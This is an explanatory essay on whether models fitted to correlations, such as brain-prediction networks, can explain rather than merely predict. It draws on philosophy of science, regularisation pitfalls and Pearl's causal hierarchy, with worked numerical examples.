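# Can learning from correlations explain anything? Prediction, causal understanding and validity in cognitive neuroscience and machine learning

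## The dispute, the basic terms and the argument in outline

Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how the brain produces perception, memory, language and other mental capacities. Over the past decade or so, its researchers have borrowed heavily from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs adjust themselves to data. Many of them now judge a model of the brain by its predictive accuracy, or how closely its outputs match recorded outcomes in data not used to fit it. Critics dispute what this accuracy can establish, because a model can match those outcomes very well without explaining why the brain responds as it does.

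Hearing research is a typical example. Researchers who study the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound, used to build their models by hand, each based on a guess. One model might describe a sound only by its frequencies, another only by its changes over time, and a third by both in combination. If the combined model best matched the activity in some patch of cortex, the researchers had learned something about that patch. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), describes what happens when an artificial neural network replaces the hand-built model. Such a network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Researchers train the network to classify natural sounds, then use the quantities it computes along the way to predict activity in the same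 patch of cortex. These quantities can predict the activity better than the best hand-built model does. But they result from training rather than a researcher's choice, and nobody knows at the outset what they represent, so critics call this replacing one black box with another.

### How a model learns from correlations

Correlation-based learning means fitting a model to recorded data by reducing its prediction error, with no information about what causes what. In an invented example, a researcher plays spoken words to a volunteer and records how strongly one patch of auditory cortex responds to each. The model is a single multiplication: predicted response = w × number of letters in the written word, where w is a number that fitting chooses.

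| Word | Used for | Letters | Speech sounds | Recorded response | Prediction at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | fitting | 2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4 |
| cat | fitting | 3 | 3 | 5.6 | 6 |
| lamp | fitting | 4 | 4 | 8.2 | 8 |
| spend | testing | 5 | 5 | 10.3 | 10 |
| basket | testing | 6 | 6 | 11.9 | 12 |

Fitting needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. Here it is the average squared difference between prediction and recording over the three fitting words. At w = 1 the model predicts 2, 3 and 4, misses by 2.2, 2.6 and 4.2, and has a loss of about 9.75. The loss is about 2.5 at w = 1.5, 0.08 at w = 2, and about 2.5 again at w = 2.5, so the fitted value is w = 2. Fitting a large network is the same kind of process, except that a computer adjusts what may be billions of numbers together, in small steps.

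A flexible model can reach a low loss by memorising quirks of its fitting data, so the researcher holds some words back to test it. The model passes, with an average squared error of 0.05 on the held-out words "spend" and "basket".

The letter-counting model is also wrong about the cortex. Suppose the patch responds to speech sounds, at about two units per sound, and spelling has no effect on it. Every word in the table has as many sounds as letters, so a model that counts letters and a model that counts sounds make identical predictions in both fitting and testing. The word "though", which has six letters and two sounds, would distinguish them, because the letter model would predict 12 units and the sound model 4.

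The mistake is a simplified version of a real one. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that learned only from written text, yet predicted activity in brain regions that process low-level features of speech. They could do this because longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken, so a model that carries information about word length can predict activity in a region that tracks sounds. Toneva's group confirmed this by locating the word-length information inside a language model and disturbing it, after which the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva adds that they caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well.

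### What the scanner records, and two kinds of model

Much of the human data in this dispute comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen and so tracks the firing of neurons only indirectly. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels deliver extra oxygen-rich blood, which the scanner can detect because blood with oxygen and blood without it have different magnetic properties. The signal is slow, peaking roughly five seconds after the activity that caused it. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, typically two or three millimetres on a side, and records one number per voxel every second or two. Each number combines the effects of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so quite different patterns of firing can give the same reading.

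An encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus or task. The researcher turns the stimulus into a list of features, such as the loudness at each frequency or the internal quantities of a trained network, and fits a weight for each feature, usually voxel by voxel, much as w was fitted to the words above. Meta's TRIBE v2 is a recent and very large example that takes video, sound and language as input. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports using more than 1,000 hours of functional MRI data from 720 people. The model reportedly predicts responses to new stimuli, in new tasks and in new people, several times more accurately than older linear encoding models.

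A decoding model goes in the opposite direction and predicts the stimulus, task or mental state from brain activity. Jack Gallant's laboratory became famous for decoding visual images from functional MRI. The philosopher Bryce Gessell was a graduate student when Gallant visited Duke University in 2016. In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, Gessell recalls that when asked over lunch about explaining mental processes, Gallant said, "I don't care about explaining anything. All I care about is predicting." This is one listener's memory of a lunch, so it is weak evidence of Gallant's philosophy. The attitude is reasonable for some purposes. *The Roles of Supervised Machine Learning in Systems Neuroscience* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019) puts solving engineering problems first among four roles for machine learning in the field, and a device that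 turns a paralysed person's brain activity into cursor movements works if the cursor goes where the person wants.

### Two fields exchange aims

In the past, models that predicted a phenomenon more often explained it too. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose equations predicted the shape of the nerve impulse and also explained it as the interplay of sodium flowing in fast and potassium flowing out slowly.

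The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that neuroscience and machine learning have been exchanging aims. Neuroscientists historically looked for causes, while machine learning researchers tried to build systems that predict. Now neuroscientists maintain Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how well they predict neural recordings and score on other benchmarks. They also train foundation models on neural data. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, define foundation models as large pretrained systems that researchers can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

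Machine-learning researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, in which they try to find the "circuits" inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. Earlier interpretability research related inputs to outputs, for instance to explain why a system refused one person a loan and granted it to another. Researchers now also look for relations among the computing elements inside the network, using methods familiar to neuroscientists, such as silencing units and recording what each one responds to.

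*Trading places* is pessimistic about both halves of the exchange. It argues that prediction cannot fully replace explanation in neuroscience without a loss of insight, and that complexity hinders the search for circuits in artificial networks in the same way as in brains. The essay then asks eight neuroscientists whether prediction can replace explanation in their field, whether circuit mapping is an adequate way to explain deep learning, and whether it is an adequate way to explain the brain. The essay bases its broad picture of the exchange on a few prominent projects on each side and does not measure how far either field as a whole has moved.

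*Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that several neuroscience teams are staking tens of millions of dollars on the idea that networks trained on enough brain data will keep improving, as language models did with text. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink have released or begun building such models this year. The article also covers a published debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it.

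Some participants in the dispute are committed optimists. The Transmitter's series *The big picture*, which includes *Trading places*, also published a call for neuroscience to accept "the bitter lesson", an artificial intelligence term for the finding that general methods with enough data and computation tend to beat hand-built knowledge. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives a reason to expect such models to succeed. Different subsets of neurons in a population reveal the same collective patterns of activity, and these patterns recur across individuals and related tasks, so a model that pools data from many brains can learn what they share. This is a good explanation of why the models predict, but critics question whether a shared pattern amounts to a mechanism.

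### The argument in steps

A mechanism, in what follows, is the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. An explanation is an account of why something happens; on the causal view, it has to tell us what would change the outcome. Understanding is what a person has who grasps an explanation and can reason with it about new cases. With these terms the critics' argument runs:

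1. Correlation-based learning rewards a model for agreement with measured outcomes.
2. Many different mechanisms can give the same agreement.
3. Explaining an outcome requires knowing which of those mechanisms is at work.
4. So predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a model explains.
5. So a field that scores its progress by accuracy can mistake what it is able to measure for what it understands.

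The opening premise is close to a definition, but it needs one qualification. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well, so agreement alone never determines which model results. Toneva gives a defender reason to be cautious about hoping that a network's bias happens to favour the brain's own solution. Engineers trained these systems for practical tasks such as predicting the next word, and the systems do not reflect brain anatomy, biological constraints or evolutionary pressures.

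The premise with the most direct evidence is that many mechanisms can fit the data equally well. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University, makes this point about face recognition in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). If several models all distinguish photographs of faces as well as people do, researchers can't use those photographs to choose between the models, some of which may work in ways entirely unlike the brain. His remedy is to generate "controversial" stimuli, images on which the models disagree. For example, one model classifies an ambiguous digit as a 3, another as a 7, and the experimenter then tests what people see. "Though" serves the same purpose in the word example. The remedy also limits the premise, because models that perform equally well on one set of stimuli may differ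 on another.

A York University study tested prediction in both directions, according to WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026). The researchers first confirmed that artificial networks predict the responses of recorded neurons well, using 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 more images in varied visual styles. They then used the neurons' responses to predict the networks' internal features. These predictions were much worse for many features, which suggests that the networks contain a good deal that the recorded neurons do not. However, any recording samples only a fraction of the neurons in a region, so a missing feature might be in cells that the researchers did not record.

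The demand that an explainer know the mechanism is more open to challenge. *Trading places* supports the demand with a medical example. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising levels of dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A learning algorithm might predict the relief from the headaches. But treating the headaches with a painkiller should not affect the relief, because the headaches don't cause it. Someone who knows only the correlation could not foresee this. Against the demand, The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) argues that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation, and that deciphering them may call for a new concept of understanding. If that is right, the critics are holding models to a standard that neuroscience often cannot meet, although a correlation like the one between headaches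 and relief would still not show what causes the relief.

According to Thompson, critics must also explain why they reject predictive accuracy as a fair sign of a neural network's worth, since neuroscientists long accepted it for hand-built models. The usual explanation is that networks are opaque, but in one sense they are fully open, because a researcher can read every parameter and activity. The letter-counting model suggests a better answer. It has one parameter and anyone can follow it, yet it is still wrong about the cortex. Understanding what a model computes therefore does not establish that the brain computes the same thing. High accuracy does not establish this either, even for hand-built models, and neuroscientists may have relied too much on accuracy when judging them.

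The last step, about a whole field, depends on logic and on the factual claim that researchers treat accuracy as the measure of progress. Toneva supports this claim when she writes that researchers often take a higher "brain score", a single number for how well a model's activity predicts the brain's, as evidence that the model is more brain-like. In her own case, people corrected the error because they knew enough about the auditory cortex to find the result suspicious. A similar result in a region that nobody understands yet might raise no suspicion.

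### Insufficient or impossible

Step 4 is the insufficiency claim that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a model is explanatory. It often appears alongside the much stronger impossibility claim that learning from correlations can *never* produce an explanatory model.

In the word example, if the researcher gives the same fitting procedure the number of sounds in each word instead of the number of letters, it arrives at the right model, with the same w = 2. If it gets both counts and the fitting data include enough words like "though", it will put the weight on sounds without anyone intervening on anything. So learning from correlations can find the right variable, but the researcher could not tell from the accuracy score on the original five words whether it had. The example is also easy for the learner because there are only two candidates. A third quantity, such as how long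 a word takes to say, might track the number of sounds so closely that no ordinary list of words would separate them.

Most of the critics so far make only the weaker claim. Serre and Pavlick write that predictive success "alone" does not guarantee scientific understanding, and they propose ways of linking a model's computations to neural mechanisms. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which sets out a contest in predicting brain responses to films, also concedes that better predictive models do not necessarily improve explanation by themselves, though any adequate explanation still has to pass the test of prediction. Toneva wants to keep the models and experiment on them, as biologists do with mice and fruit flies. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* concludes that AI models "have not yet learned to explain", which leaves open the possibility that they could.

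*Trading places* comes closest to the stronger claim. It holds that identifying causal mechanisms requires measuring and manipulating a system's component processes to see which predictive relations survive which interventions. (An intervention sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing it.) Taken strictly, this means that no amount of passive observation is enough. It still allows researchers to fit a model to correlations first and then test it by experiment.

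To get from insufficiency to impossibility, a critic would have to add to the five steps the premise that no combination of recorded data and defensible assumptions or inductive bias could single out the right mechanism among its rivals. Statisticians call this a question of identifiability, and the answer depends on the data and assumptions in each case.

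## Why a correct prediction need not be an explanation

The claim that a correct prediction need not be an explanation conflicts with an idea that shaped mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science. On this view, explaining an event and predicting it use the same reasoning and differ only in whether the event has already happened.

### Hempel's thesis

The best-known defence came from the philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Hempel held that the basic kind of explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises state particular facts and at least one general law, and its conclusion is that the event being explained occurred. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from *nomos*, the Greek word for law.

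Hempel borrowed an example from John Dewey, who was washing dishes when he saw soap bubbles swell out from under hot tumblers he had set upside down on a plate, then shrink back. The explanation combines two facts, that the glasses were hotter than the air around them and that they stood in soapy water, with laws about how heat flows and how gases expand. Together these imply that the trapped air warmed and pushed the soap film outwards, and that the film receded as the glass cooled. Anyone who had known these facts and laws beforehand could have predicted the bubbles. According to Hempel, the argument gives us understanding because it shows that we should have expected what happened.

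His example of Torricelli's work on air pressure shows how an explanation can lead to new predictions. A lift pump can't raise water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli proposed that the weight of the atmosphere pushes the water up and can balance only that much. Mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so the atmosphere should support only about 2.4 feet (34/14) of mercury, which Torricelli confirmed by experiment. Pascal's brother-in-law then carried a mercury tube up the Puy-de-Dôme, and the column shortened with height, as it should if less air is pressing down from above.

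Hempel's thesis contains two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the relevant facts in time. The second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel defended the first claim and left the second open, but the second matters more in the dispute over brain models.

### The barometer and the flagpole

A falling barometer is a useful warning of a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Pumping air out of a sealed case with a barometer inside lowers the reading without causing a storm.

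Hempel discussed the example of Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but we would not say that the patient has a fever because of the spots. Hempel suggested that we may be reluctant to say this because we doubt the law. Perhaps injecting a little virus into the cheek would produce spots without the full disease, in which case "spots are always followed by measles" is not a law and the deduction fails. This protects his theory, but he has to imagine an intervention to decide whether the regularity is a law. Producing the spots artificially and seeing what follows is already a test of whether they cause the fever.

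The flagpole is a harder case for Hempel because nobody doubts the law. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan θ on level ground when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. At 45 degrees, tan θ is 1, so a 10 m pole casts a 10 m shadow. We can also use the law and the angle to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both deductions are valid, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out, only the deduction from pole to shadow seems to explain anything. If we put up a 12 m pole instead, the shadow becomes 12 m long. If we keep the 10 m pole and wait until the sun sinks to 30 degrees, the shadow lengthens to about 17 m, but the pole's height doesn't change.

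R-squared, which many modellers report, has the same defect. It is the share of the variation in one quantity that a regression on another accounts for, and researchers often call it "explained variance". For a field of poles with the sun at 45 degrees, height explains 100 per cent of the variance in shadow length, and vice versa. Thompson warns that scientific writers often confuse this statistical sense of "explain" with the scientific one. Her example is the 2019 Algonauts contest, whose organisers wrote that much of the measured signal "remains unexplained", although the contest scored models on how much of the signal they could predict.

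A deduction can also include a premise that is irrelevant to why its conclusion is true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so we can predict with certainty that he won't, but the pills are not the reason.

Israel Scheffler gave the example closest to machine learning, in which we predict without stating a law. A long record of tests on metals lets us predict that the next piece of metal will resist an electric current more when heated, but the record does not explain why. Hempel replied that, on some theories of probability, anyone who makes such a prediction tacitly assumes a statistical law about how the cases were sampled, and he thought such a law could explain. But a law that new samples will behave like the old ones does not explain why metals behave this way. A fitted model that extends a pattern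 from recorded cases to new ones has much the same limitation.

### What the rival accounts require

Most later philosophers agreed that Hempel had left something out but disagreed about what. Salmon thought it was physical causation. On his mature account, we explain an event by tracing the processes and collisions that led to it. A genuine causal process can carry a mark, the way a scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies. A moving shadow can't carry one, because a distortion made by holding an object in the light at one point disappears once the shadow has moved on.

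Salmon's account rules out shadows as explanations, but it doesn't identify which features of a real process matter. When a chalked cue strikes a billiard ball, it transfers both momentum and blue chalk to the ball, but only the momentum explains where the ball goes next. Christopher Hitchcock raised this objection, which is serious for anyone who wants to know which of a model's variables explain an outcome. Salmon's account also works poorly for large systems. Nobody can trace every collision in a mole of gas, which has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and most of the detail would make no difference to the final pressure.

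On James Woodward's account, as Thompson summarises it, to explain a phenomenon is to show what it depends on, so that we can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The chalk doesn't explain the second ball's motion, because the ball would move the same way if we wiped the chalk off. The force of the strike does help explain it, because the ball would move faster if we struck harder. An explanatory model therefore has to predict correctly what happens when we intervene as well as what we observe when we don't, but it need not describe everything between cause and effect.

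Carl Craver and other "new mechanists" want an explanation to show how a cause produces its effect. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery, which is enough for Woodward, but it doesn't show how the drug works. Thompson sets out a two-part test from this school for computational models. The variables in the model must correspond to identifiable parts of the mechanism, and the causal relations between the variables must correspond to what those parts do to one another.

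Craver applies the standard so strictly that he considers even the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse only a "mechanism sketch". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), he objects that the model gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular machinery that opens and closes them.

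Critics reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. Thompson describes a group of neurons that differ greatly in their molecular make-up but share the same relation between input current and firing rate. An abstract model can explain why they all behave alike only because it leaves out their differences. This seems right for questions about what many systems have in common, but a doctor who wants to repair a faulty channel in one kind of cell still needs to know the molecular details.

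Philip Kitcher bases his account on a different idea, unification. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes the general view that the strongest explanations account for many apparently unrelated phenomena with a few principles. Later writers have linked this to the idea of a theory as a compressed description. Kitcher's answer to the flagpole problem is that we already explain the sizes of objects by how they were made or grew, so adding a second method that derives sizes from shadows would give us more principles and no new conclusions. For a model, the test is whether the principles that fit one set of data also cover others without new adjustments each time.

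### Ptolemy's epicycles

Ptolemy's astronomy, developed in Alexandria in the second century, is the standard example of good predictions from a wrong mechanism. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it stops, moves backwards for some weeks, then resumes its course. Ptolemy placed Mars on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth. When Mars is on the inner part of the epicycle, its backward motion is faster than the centre's forward motion, so it appears to go backwards.

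A little vector arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose for simplicity that the planets move round the Sun in circles at constant speed. Let p be the position of Mars as measured from the Sun, and e the position of the Earth as measured from the Sun. An observer on Earth then sees Mars at p − e. Now put the Earth at rest, let a point trace the circle p around it, and attach to that point a smaller circle, −e. The sum is again p − e. The Sun-centred and Earth-centred models agree about the direction of Mars on every night, past and future, so no quantity of such records could favour one over the other. (Ptolemy's full system also had off-centre circles and uneven speeds, which this leaves out.)

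| Account | Verdict on the epicycles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Right form, but not a true explanation | The deduction is valid, but its premises are false |
| Salmon | No explanation | The centre of the epicycle is an empty point, which can't carry a mark |
| Woodward | No explanation | The Earth doesn't move in the model, so it can't say what would happen if the Earth's orbit changed |
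| Craver | No explanation | The circles correspond to no parts of the solar system |
| Kitcher | A weaker explanation than the Sun-centred one | Each outer planet's epicycle has to keep step with the Sun, and the model gives no reason why |

The verdicts largely agree, but the standards behind them have different drawbacks. In Newton's theory, which eventually replaced the epicycles, gravity acts across empty space. Salmon's standard, read literally, would make that theory unexplanatory too, a result many philosophers refuse to accept. Only Kitcher's verdict comes in degrees. Epicycles unify a good deal, but the Sun-centred model unifies more, because it replaces several separate coincidences with one fact, the Earth's yearly orbit. Kitcher's is also the only standard here that someone could apply from records of planetary directions alone. The others depend on knowing what is really in the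 sky, or what would happen if it changed.

The accounts agree much less about artificial networks. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and other neuroscientists and philosophers, argues that people who disagree about whether these networks explain vision may be using different standards of explanation. Someone who requires an accurate causal description can reject a network that someone else accepts for the insight it gives. The paper also argues that explanation comes in degrees. A network's layered arrangement might tell us something about the brain even if the way it learned does not. This seems a sensible way to divide the question, although a high prediction score can't show which features of the network are responsible for it.

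### The case for judging models by prediction

None of this helps a researcher who has no way to find out that their explanation is wrong, and the strongest defence of prediction starts from that problem. Leo Breiman, a statistician, argued in 2001 that his colleagues habitually assumed a model of how their data arose, fitted it, and drew conclusions about nature. If the model imitates nature badly, those conclusions describe the model rather than nature. In 2017 the psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made a similar argument about psychology and urged the field to concentrate on predicting held-out data.

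Suppose a psychologist measures ten traits in 21 people and regresses some outcome on all ten. Even if the traits have nothing to do with the outcome, the regression will "explain" half of its variance on average, because the expected R-squared is the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of people, or 10/20. The psychologist could write a persuasive story about each weight, but on new people the model would on average do worse than guessing the mean. An explanation that fails in this way explains nothing, however plausible its causal story. Researchers can detect the failure with held-out data even if they disagree about what an explanation is.

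In a 2009 paper, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas gave prediction a role in explanation without trying to revive Hempel's thesis. She proposed that an explanation is a tool for thinking that helps us generate new predictions, and that we check the explanation by testing them. Torricelli's account of the pump fits this view well. His idea of a sea of air led people to try mercury and to climb a mountain, and either test could have contradicted it.

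These arguments show that failure at prediction should count heavily against a model, but not that success is enough to make it an explanation. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, quotes Yarkoni and Westfall as saying that a biased and psychologically implausible model can often predict better than one that is closer to the real mechanism.

A model that wrongly treats a real cause as having no effect can predict better than one that includes it. Suppose a one-standard-deviation increase in some factor raises an outcome by 0.1, but the sample is so small that the estimate of this effect is typically off by 0.3. Including the factor adds about 0.3² = 0.09 to the average squared error on new cases, whereas leaving it out adds only 0.1² = 0.01. A researcher who selects models by held-out accuracy would therefore discard a real cause, and would be right to do so if forecasting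 were the only aim.

### The prediction-explanation fallacy

The "prediction-explanation fallacy", as Del Giudice calls it, is using a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering what its builders gave up to make it predict well. They often give up unbiased weights, for example by using regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. The penalty makes predictions vary less from sample to sample but biases the weights by design.

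In a simple example, the outcome is y = 2·x1, and a second variable, x2, is an exact copy of x1 that has no effect on y. A linear model with weights a and b predicts a·x1 + b·x2, which equals (a + b)·x1 because x2 = x1. Any two weights that add up to 2 therefore predict y perfectly.

| Weights on x1 and x2 | Prediction when both are 3 | Sum of squared weights | Prediction if someone sets x2 to 5 |
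|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 and 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared weights. It therefore favours the middle row and gives x1 and x2 equal weights, both slightly below 1 because of the penalty. If x2 were only a close copy of x1, the weights would be nearly equal. A researcher who read them as a list of causes would report that x2 matters as much as x1, when x2 has no effect on the outcome. The true outcome stays at 6 when someone changes x2 alone, so the last column distinguishes the three models. Held-out data can't distinguish them as long as x2 remains a copy of x1, just as letters matched speech sounds in the five words of the earlier example.

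Another popular method, the LASSO, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in every row, so it has no basis for choosing between the rows. When variables are near-copies, a small chance variation in the data can decide which one stays in the model. Breiman called the general problem of different models fitting about equally well the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The effect is common in practice. Del Giudice cites a comparison of 179 classification programs on 121 datasets, in which dozens of programs usually performed equally well or nearly so.

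His main examples come from brain imaging. In 2019 Luo and colleagues trained a program to tell men's brains from women's by the three-dimensional shape of the cortex, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. They then used its weights to say where the main differences between male and female brains lie. Their map showed a few scattered regions, but the method was based on the assumption that only a few features would matter. In the same year, Anderson and colleagues reached 93 per cent with other programs, but took their maps from a separate descriptive analysis instead of the weights.

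Researchers can also make the reverse mistake, taking disagreement between predictive models as evidence that there is no stable pattern to find. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who holds that emotions have no fixed signatures in the brain, cited disagreement between studies that decode emotions from brain scans about which patterns distinguish them. Del Giudice replies that such models would be likely to disagree even if the signatures were perfectly stable, because equally good predictors can rely on different voxels. He adds that this doesn't show Barrett's theory to be false. His reply is strong, but it also implies that one model's map isn't good evidence for a stable pattern, since an equally good model might produce a different map.

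The criticism is weaker in large samples, where regularisation matters less. Regularisation can also improve an explanation when its assumptions are true, as when only a few causes are at work. Part of the criticism may also not apply to very large networks. Del Giudice accepts that some of them predict well with little bias, and says their weakness is that they are hard to interpret. But he may be underestimating the problem, since all three models in the table make unbiased predictions and two of them are still wrong about x2.

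He recommends, as one remedy, examining the whole set of good models instead of only the best one. In the example, the researcher would then see that the weight on x2 can be 0, 1 or 2 with no loss of accuracy, so the data can't settle what role x2 plays. Settling that would require outside knowledge about causes, or an experiment.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The flagpole and copied-variable examples show that even predictions that are never wrong can fail to explain, so greater accuracy alone cannot turn a prediction into an explanation.

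Whether prediction is necessary for explanation depends on what counts as a prediction. Michael Scriven objected to Hempel with the case of paresis, a disease that only syphilis causes but that few syphilis patients develop. The infection seems to explain a patient's paresis, though a doctor who knew only of the infection would have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis. Hempel answered that syphilis alone can't be the explanation, or else buying a ticket would explain winning a lottery. A full explanation would add whatever made this patient susceptible, and anyone who knew that in advance could have predicted the paresis.

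This is a fair description of a complete explanation, but it is too strict for the partial explanations scientists usually have. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and an uninfected neighbour does not, and preventing the infection would have prevented the paresis. So a model can explain something without predicting individual cases well. It also doesn't have to be the most accurate model available, as the factor with the effect of 0.1 shows.

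A weaker requirement still holds, which is that an explanatory model must have consequences for data that weren't used to build it. If those consequences keep turning out false, even after allowing for noise and missing facts, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Many models that explain nothing will also meet this requirement. On the causal view, an explanatory model must also correctly predict what happens when someone changes x2 and leaves x1 alone.

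## What correlations can and cannot show about causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics for working out when recorded data can predict the effects of an intervention. He sorts questions into three levels. Even complete data at one level usually leave some questions at the next unanswered.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The lowest level concerns observation. P(Y|X) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X occurred, such as the share of patients with a certain symptom who have a certain disease. The middle level concerns intervention. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, as when a person with a headache wonders whether an aspirin would cure it. The top level concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently. For example, the person took the aspirin and her headache went away,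 and she wonders whether it would have gone away without the aspirin.

*On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three levels using a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. Each equation calculates the variable's value from its direct causes and from chance factors outside the model. Intervening on X means replacing X's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

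In one of their examples, someone rolls two dice and reports only the sum and the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference stays at 1 in 6.

### A drug, its side effects and improvement

The Parkinson's drug that relieves symptoms and also causes headaches can illustrate the same distinction with some invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 patients enter a trial and half, chosen at random, get the drug. Of the patients who take it, 80 per cent get headaches and 70 per cent improve. Of those who don't, 10 per cent get headaches and 20 per cent improve. Within each group, patients with headaches are exactly as likely to improve as patients without them.

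| | Improved, among those with side effects | Improved, among those without |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 280 of 400 | 70 of 100 |
| No drug | 10 of 50 | 90 of 450 |
| All patients | 290 of 450 (64%) | 160 of 550 (29%) |

So P(improve | side effect) is about 0.64 and P(improve | no side effect) is about 0.29. A program that predicts improvement from side effects would do fairly well on new patients from the same trial.

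Now suppose the researchers give every patient something harmless that causes the drug's side effect, headaches. This doesn't change how the drug works, so 350 of the 500 patients on the drug still improve, along with 100 of the other 500. The improvement rate is 450 in 1,000, or 0.45. It is also 0.45 if the researchers instead prevent all headaches with a painkiller.

The two calculations differ only in how they weight the groups. Among patients who happen to have side effects, 400 of 450 took the drug, so the observed rate is (400/450 × 0.7) + (50/450 × 0.2) ≈ 0.64. When the researchers decide who has side effects, the weights go back to half and half, and the rate is (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45.

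If nobody recorded who took the drug, the data cover only side effects and improvement, and at least three causal models fit them perfectly. In the first, which is the true one, the unrecorded drug causes both. In the second, side effects occur in 45 per cent of patients and raise the chance of improvement from 29 to 64 per cent. In the third, improvement causes the side effects.

| Model | Improvement rate with side effects forced on / off | Side-effect rate with improvement forced on / off |
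|---|---|---|
| Drug causes both | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Side effects cause improvement | 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Improvement causes side effects | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.29 |

All three assign the same probability to every combination of side effects and improvement, so they are equally accurate on any held-out patients from the trial and differ only in their predictions about interventions.

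In this example the correlation suggests an effect where there is none. A correlation can also make a harmful treatment look helpful, as in a case that Bareinboim and colleagues work through. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, which prompts their doctors to prescribe a drug. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the hospital's records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated patients. But if everyone took the drug, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody took it. A model fitted to the records would predict survival well while doctors kept prescribing the drug in the same way, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who else should get the drug.

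### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every structural causal model, some questions at one level can't be answered even with complete knowledge of the level below. Complete knowledge means knowing the exact probabilities, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

"Almost every" means that if someone picked a structural causal model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over the possible models, the probability of picking an exception would be zero. Exceptions still exist, such as a model in which Y always copies X, where experiments settle every question about what would have happened.

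For the step from observation to intervention there are no exceptions at all. Whatever the true model, another one agrees with it about every observation and disagrees about some intervention. If the variables are correlated, the rival can have a single hidden cause that sets all of them, so that changing one does nothing to the others. If they are uncorrelated, the rival can contain an effect that the data conceal. Bareinboim and colleagues give equations for a concealed effect, which amount to four equally common sorts of patient:

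| Patients | Treated in practice? | Recovers untreated? | Recovers if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Yes | No | No |
| A quarter | No | No | Yes |
| A quarter | No | Yes | Yes |
| A quarter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the records, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

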